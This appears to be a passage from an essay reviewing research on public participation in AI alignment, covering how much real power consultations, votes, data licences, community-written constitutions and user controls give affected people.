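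*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) uses Arnstein's categories to sort the methods that AI practitioners mentioned. It puts citizens' juries under citizen power, workshops under tokenism and surveys under non-participation. But the method alone doesn't determine how much power participants have, because a company that is free to ignore a citizens' jury has only consulted it, and a survey gives respondents real power if its result binds the company. Arnstein's ladder is therefore more useful for rating each decision separately than for rating methods. Participants in the 2023 Anthropic project had considerable power over which statements passed and almost none over what Anthropic did next.

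Full community control isn't always best, even though Arnstein ranks it highest. A community has a strong claim to decide how a model portrays its own members, but a weaker one to approve instructions that would endanger other people. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* accepts that a group that advocates violence should arguably not get a platform.

### How AI projects share decisions

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. The team rated each project on a scale from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. Most projects were at the consulting end.

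| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders identified and chose the participants | 74 |
| Participants had a say in the model's type, features, objectives or thresholds | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

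The zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose their sample, since a project that abandoned AI would be unlikely to appear in a set of papers about designing it. The choice of sample is a weaker explanation for the other rows. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once, so those participants had no later chance to object to how the researchers interpreted their answers.

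The interviewees often wanted to share more power but lacked the time, money or permission. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was still better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that participation can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful.

Many projects used proxies instead of the people affected. Teachers stood in for children, and user experience specialists relayed participants' views to engineers. In other cases, participants trained a model to vote on their behalf, such as one that an interviewee had built to allocate resources. Participants might begin by caring only about resources near their own homes, but start to consider poverty and income as they compared options. A model trained on their early choices would keep voting for priorities they no longer held, so participants would need the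 right to revise or withdraw the model after training it.

Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The interviewees mostly thought public participation was good for society, and some thought it was good for business. But the method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, usually subject experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in these companies gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

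Several obstacles kept it that way. Participation took time and money, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies gained little by publishing what they learned. General-purpose models made participation harder still, because people struggled to discuss a system that might be used for almost anything. One practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, which shows that whoever approves the results can discard the input already gathered.

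The interviews predate Anthropic's public constitution and OpenAI's study, so companies may now do more. But most interviewees were already interested in participation, so the sample probably overstated how common it was.

More recent evidence suggests that business priorities still dominate. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten. The documents recommended involving people, partly to rebalance decision-making power, but the practitioners' reasons were mainly commercial, such as value to customers and compliance with rules. Of the 130 survey respondents, 99 came from a paid research platform, so the survey may not represent the industry, but its finding agrees with the earlier interviews.

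*Participatory AI* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in projects that follow the Scandinavian tradition. In a manufacturing project, the researchers alone chose the technical AI methods. In agriculture, farmers shared data with a startup but didn't own it, and larger farms benefited more from the results. An education project was a partial exception, because students' labels directly shaped how the model was specialised. Labelling may therefore be one of the easier technical stages to open to participants.

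### What official records leave out

Organisations may also fail to act on input because of how they record it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analyses 22 documents about three systems used by public agencies in the United States. It argues that agencies keep input in forms they can count and file, such as attendance figures and coded feedback. A request to adjust a system fits these forms, but an objection to having the system at all often doesn't. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap.

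One of the systems scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls a hotline in Allegheny County. According to a county document, officials held meetings to seek community input, including six about this project. The outside stakeholders named in an evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed affected families among the participants. Other researchers had recorded families' objections to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but those objections don't appear in the official documents.

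In 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that the city had used facial recognition against Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council reduced her criticism of racial surveillance to one preference about public-safety tools, which other preferences outweighed. Their evidence is a news report of the hearing, which may have left out a councillor's reply.

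The formats that developers translate input into can filter it in the same way. People can use a principle such as "choose the response that is most careful" to ask for a more careful model, but not to say "don't build this". Preference labels have the same limit, because someone who dislikes the whole product must still choose between two of its responses. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation tends to feel tokenistic to people when it begins after others have fixed the objectives and datasets. It recommends involving people when a city commissions and buys a system, while a refusal can still affect the outcome.

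### The dispute over participation without power

Some critics think this kind of consultation does harm. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* cites a warning by Sloane and colleagues about participation-washing, in which a show of inclusion hides cheap or unpaid labelling work and gives communities no meaningful influence. Birhane and colleagues, quoted by Delgado and colleagues, point out that a group member who never votes, writes or acts is included but does not participate. According to Groves and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that people may help build a product that harms them.

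*Decentralising LLM Alignment* argues from the link between knowledge and power. Only wealthy organisations can train the most capable models, so they get to define what counts as helpful or harmful. Their models spread those definitions to a very large audience, which makes the definitions seem normal and strengthens the organisations further. On this view, public input may help the organisations most, because it makes their rules look legitimate. The paper concludes that inclusion efforts can't remove the power of those who run them.

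Developers and pragmatists reply that some requests are infeasible, such as the 2023 request that the model report illegal activity. Others look harmless in one conversation but become unsafe at scale, which was OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political persuasion. They also argue that requests can contradict one another, and that if a chatbot injures someone, regulators and courts will seek to hold the company that released it responsible, not the volunteers who approved a rule.

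These are good reasons for a company to have some power to refuse, but much weaker reasons for it to make all the other decisions too. A company that must refuse an unsafe rule can still publish its reason, show participants the evidence and let them propose a safer version. Legal responsibility for the product also does not require the company to choose every question or do all the editing.

The time people give and the authority they have are separate matters, and the remaining objection, that deep participation doesn't scale, is mainly about time. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees imagined participants coming to the office and "making every decision with me", which would leave them no time for the rest of their lives. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man. STELA's participants spent three hours in focus groups and had no vote on the final rules. A representative who can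 block a rule might need less time than that to vote, though understanding the rule well enough to vote could take much longer.

Suresh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that participation should mostly happen within specific domains, such as clinical care, financial services and journalism. They distinguish three layers, with the general-purpose model as the foundation. In the middle layer, people in one domain develop shared tools, norms and governance. In the top layer, affected communities shape a particular application, such as a system for one hospital. A patient can discuss how a chatbot should explain a diagnosis far more easily than how a general-purpose model should behave, and one set of clinical norms can serve many hospitals.

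This proposal addresses the lack of context that Groves and colleagues' interviewees described, and it reduces repeated work. But communities at the upper layers still depend on whoever controls the general-purpose model, since an update to it can change how their application behaves. People working in the same domain can also disagree sharply. The groups that tested the feminicide classifiers all worked on violence against women, but they needed different definitions of a relevant article.

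### Votes and vetoes

A ratification vote lets participants accept or reject a finished text before anyone uses it. Bell and colleagues recommended such a vote for constitutions made by their method. Konya and colleagues held a partial version, in which the public voted on objectives but not on the rules that experts derived from them.

How much power users get from a vote on a proposed rule depends on what happens after a "no". Suppose a travel assistant never mentions steps. Wheelchair users want it to mention them before the distance, but the company proposes a rule that it mention steps only when asked. Most of the users may vote "yes", because a "no" would leave them with nothing. The company could then report that most users approved a rule none of them had requested. The users would have more power if a "no" sent the rule back for redrafting, or if they could put their own wording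 to the vote.

The clearest evidence about binding controls comes from laws on surveillance technology, not from language models. In Oakland, California, the city council must approve any new surveillance technology. The council must first consider a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission, and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. The commission has no veto, since the council can overrule it, but the council can't lawfully skip the review. The documents that Pandey and Saxena examined placed no comparable duty on officials in Allegheny County.

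The law did not guarantee compliance. A lawsuit alleged that the Oakland police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to gather information or press departments to comply. A panel with a veto over a chatbot's rules would similarly need access to test results and paid help to interpret them.

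Exceptions can weaken a binding rule as well. In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that required a public hearing and a council vote before the city deployed new surveillance technology. But it let the police continue or expand surveillance without council approval in "exigent circumstances", and define that term themselves. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope". An AI company would do the equivalent if it promised to respect a community's veto except when safety required otherwise, and it alone decided when that was. Such an exception may be necessary, but an outside body could review each use of it.

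### Licences that communities can withdraw

A community that owns its data can refuse a project before anyone translates anything. Te Hiku Media licenses its recordings of te reo Māori. *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, citing Birhane and colleagues, reports that the licence lets Māori people decide who may use their data and under what conditions. Te Hiku could therefore build its own speech recogniser and still control how other organisations used the recordings, whereas the farmers who shared data with the startup had no such control.

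A data licence has practical limits. The community must notice a breach and pay to enforce the terms. A company that can gather similar speech from elsewhere doesn't need permission. Once a company has trained a model on the data, withdrawing the licence doesn't remove what the model has learned.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* proposes a way round the last problem, with video-game characters as an imagined example. A community would train a LoRA matrix, a small set of numbers that adjusts a general-purpose model but stays separate from it. A game studio would pay for a licence to add the matrix to its model, so that characters from that community spoke in a way community members accepted. If a storyline became disrespectful, the community could revoke the licence and the studio would have to remove the matrix. Members who disagreed with the majority could train their own version.

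Nobody has tested whether communities would be satisfied with characters made this way. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* acknowledges that many communities lack the money, time or expertise needed, and that the studio would still control the story. For a chatbot that advises voters, the paper instead prefers central oversight with input from parties, citizens and independent monitors, because a separate chatbot for each party could deepen political divisions.

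### Constitutions that communities write and keep

After its work with Anthropic, CIP tried to give groups control of a whole constitution. CIP's *Community Models* describes a web-based tool that lets a group propose principles, vote on them and keep those with high support in every opinion group. The constitution then guides a model without retraining. The model compares each question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it.

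CIP describes its work with three communities:

- Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain technology policy with local examples.
- Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and respect for the country's religions and cultures. They asked the model to recommend local solutions before outside ones.
- The Second Life Project, a group for people returning to society after long prison sentences, wanted a safe place for questions they couldn't ask elsewhere. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what people tell them, so the group wanted the model always to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer.

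The last rule shows what a group can contribute when it sets its own question. A careful outsider might well write "Speak to your parole officer" as standard advice, but members of the group knew that the advice could put them at risk. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

All three communities finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but many participants hardly used it. CIP gives several reasons. Most people use chatbots alone, for their own tasks, and can usually get what they want by rewording a request to a leading commercial model. Groups also found it easier to agree on broad values such as fairness than to say where existing chatbots failed them. CIP also says it hadn't planned well enough how the finished models would reach people.

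CIP's post gives no usage figures and no comparison with ordinary chatbots, so it's unclear which of these reasons mattered most. Still, the result weakens the idea that people will prefer a model because they helped govern it. In Callon's terms, the participants accepted a role in writing the constitution but not the role of users.

CIP now recommends community control for systems that individuals can't easily avoid or adjust, such as AI tutors across a school district, hospital triage, or software that manages a court's cases. This is reasonable, because a pupil can't switch tutors by rewording a question. But the institutions that buy these systems would have to give up some authority, which the three communities never had to ask of anyone. CIP also advises groups to start with specific failures and to show how their model's answers differ from an ordinary model's.

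### Control while people use a model

*Co-Constructing Alignment* examines authority at a later stage, when someone is already using a model and dislikes what it does. Twelve researchers from several disciplines spent two weeks keeping diaries of occasions when a language model's response didn't fit their needs, then took part in four workshops of about three hours each. One participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another had asked how to design a study safely and received advice that would have involved people who were in a mental-health crisis.

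The participants then imagined ways to intervene. One proposed a map showing which part of the world an answer relied on, with a compass to shift its focus. Another wanted sliders for balancing one value against another. Some ideas were for using the model less, such as a daily limit and a guide to when it was unlikely to help. The researchers treat choosing not to use the model as a legitimate way to act on one's values, which few other methods of collecting input allow for.

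The team didn't build any of these controls. They argue that existing techniques could support such controls, for example by adding the user's choices to the model's instructions, adjusting its internal signals as it writes, or filtering several possible answers. They warn that without a working connection to the model, a slider would give users only the appearance of control. The participants came from the researchers' academic networks, and even they found it difficult to turn their values into specific controls.

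When users can adjust a model as they use it, two people who want opposite things can both get them, which a vote can't achieve. This helps less when a user doesn't know that an answer is one-sided and so has no reason to change the setting. Companies also choose which controls to offer. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* cites the objection that commercial customisation usually stays within the company's own moral framework, so users can choose only among options the company already accepts.

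It also gives users more work. One participant had no interest in learning tricks for writing better prompts, and several said they wouldn't always want to correct a model that had gone wrong. *Co-Constructing Alignment* therefore recommends keeping such controls optional and having systems ask for input only when it is likely to matter. The paper also insists that developers stay responsible for a model's defaults and for the harm it causes, however many settings users can change.
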